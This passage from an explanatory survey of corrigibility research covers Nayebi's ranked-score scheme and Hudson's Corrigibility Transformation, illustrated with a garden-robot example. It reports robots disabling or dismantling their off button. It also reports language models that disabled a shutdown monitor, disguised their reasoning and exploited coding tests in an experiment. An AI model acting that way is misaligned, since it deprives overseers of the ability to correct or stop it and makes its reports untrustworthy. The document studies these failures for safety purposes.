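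Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate scores and ranks them.

| Rank | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | Minus the average change in the expected value of auxiliary goals, an AUP-style penalty between 0 and 1 |
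| 5 | Task | The ordinary task reward, between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores with weights α₁ to α₅, each larger than the next. The weights also have to satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here |c_min| is the size of the mildest impact that must outweigh the task. In the garden, B is 40. If |c_min| is 0.1, weights of 3,000, 2,000, 1,700, 1,600 and 1 meet all the conditions. With these weights, waiting for approval scores 6,000 more than acting alone on deference. Acting alone could score at most 3,400 more on truthfulness, 1,600 more on caution and 80 more on the task, or 5,080 in total, so the robot always waits.

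This result holds even though a robot that knows nothing about plants overrates the short route by 50. The proof uses only the limit B on the task reward, so it works whether or not the task reward is correct. It also doesn't require a rational human. Reward uncertainty doesn't give this protection when the true reward is missing from the robot's hypotheses.

Deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and Nayebi proves that either can occur without the other. Nayebi's argument that the agent benefits people on average relies on Carey and Everitt's proof, which requires, among other things, that the human ask for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse. The mother doesn't meet this condition because she misses 5% of dangerous trips, so the average of −2 doesn't contradict the theorem.

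### What happens when the scores are wrong

A real agent would have to learn these scores and would make mistakes. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies, or causes a penalized impact:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

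Each Δ is the margin by which a safety score outweighs anything that could compete with it. The term ε_model is the largest error in the agent's total score in any situation, and ε_ctrl is how far its plan falls short of the best one. Halving both errors halves the bound. This relationship expresses the first test of graceful degradation mathematically, although the bound limits the probability of failure rather than the loss.

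In the garden, the margins are 920, 1,720 and 80, so the first bracket is about 0.014. If the learned deference score is wrong by 0.001, the total score is wrong by 3 and the bound is 17%. If the deference score is wrong by 0.01, the bound is 170%, which rules out nothing. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the same error in deference then changes the total by ten times as much.

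Nayebi's abstract describes the learned scores as having a small mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. An agent can have a very small average error and still be badly wrong in one rare situation, which is how a missing feature typically causes harm.

The theorem for many decisions is much weaker. It requires every margin to exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B_max is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The third margin can't be larger than α₄, while the conditions on the weights make B_max more than 4.5 times α₄. Both can hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. Such an agent gives the next step less than a tenth of the weight it gives the current one. The AUP experiments in the grid worlds used a γ of 0.996. Even with γ at 0.09, the bound for ten steps contains a factor of about 2.8 billion. The guarantee is therefore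 almost useless for agents that plan ahead, though the result for a single decision still stands.

The AUP-style score also depends on a baseline. The 2025 version assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the agent would be penalised for changes it didn't cause. The 2026 version compares the agent's action with how the world would develop if the agent did nothing at that step. Nayebi's design requires any agents the original agent creates to inherit the five scores, which would stop it from building an unrestricted cart, provided it recognises the cart as an agent.

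The 2025 version suggests ways to estimate each score for a language model, such as using the probability of a stop token for deference and a factual-accuracy test for truthfulness. The 2026 version cautions that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models.

This requires a great deal of human attention, because the best policy is to wait for approval every time. If the bed contains only weeds, the family loses 0.5 per trip to false alarms, and the mother has to judge every trip. *The Oversight Game* addresses the complementary problem of when to use oversight if people have limited time for it.

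### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and changes it so that the agent has no reason to resist correction. The method first lets the agent refuse orders at no cost. An agent that can refuse freely has no need to spend anything on disabling the button. The method then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

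$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1]$$

Here a₀ means taking action a and refusing any order, and a₁ means taking it and accepting orders. Q_G(s, a₀) is the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal G if it refuses, and δ is the bonus. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and considers no later reward, so it has nothing to gain from protecting its goal for the future.

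Suppose the robot has no hypothesis about plants, disabling the button lowers the reward by 0.2, and δ is 0.1. The robot expects a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, refuse orders | 10 | 10 |
| Short route, accept orders | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, take the short route, refuse orders | 9.8 | 9.8 |
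| Disable the button, take the short route, accept orders | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Under the original goal, the robot does better by refusing the mother's order to stop. After the transformation, it takes the short route but stops if she tells it to, even though it still believes that the route is worth 10 and that she is probably making a mistake. Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't itself put a value on which goal the agent has, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone sends an order. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway through, which matters if the robot is already driving towards the plants.

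In one grid world, an agent could disable two kinds of shutdown signal, one legitimate and one illegitimate. The transformed agent usually disabled only the illegitimate one. Agents with ordinary training, extra rewards for accepting orders, or hard-coded acceptance almost never did this. In a second world, agents earned reward for picking fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. The transformed agent behaved most like the intended policy, but an agent given a large reward for accepting changes did about as well.

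Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to do this. When the prompt described the original goal, the models disabled the monitor in 73% of the cases where they could. When it described the transformed goal, they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time. As intended, the transformation reduced the models' attempts to avoid detection and shutdown without improving the goal itself. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on the transformed goal.

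The method has no built-in way to recognize helpers. Hudson's extension penalizes creating agents that resist correction, but it assumes a known list of actions that create them, and Armstrong found those actions hard to define.

The transformation also removes only the agent's reasons for avoiding correction. If disabling the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent has no reason to leave it alone, so Hudson advises making any interference reduce the reward at least slightly. Carey's robot that finds another use for the button's parts is a harder case. Suppose those parts make the short route worth 10.3. Disabling the button and accepting orders would then earn 10.4, more than any other plan, so the robot would dismantle the button even though it remained willing to obey.

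Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect of something else, or do serious damage before anyone can intervene, and suggests conservative methods such as AUP for both problems. If the mother is out when the robot reaches the bed, its willingness to stop won't help because she isn't there to stop it, but a penalty that counts harm to the plants will still protect them.
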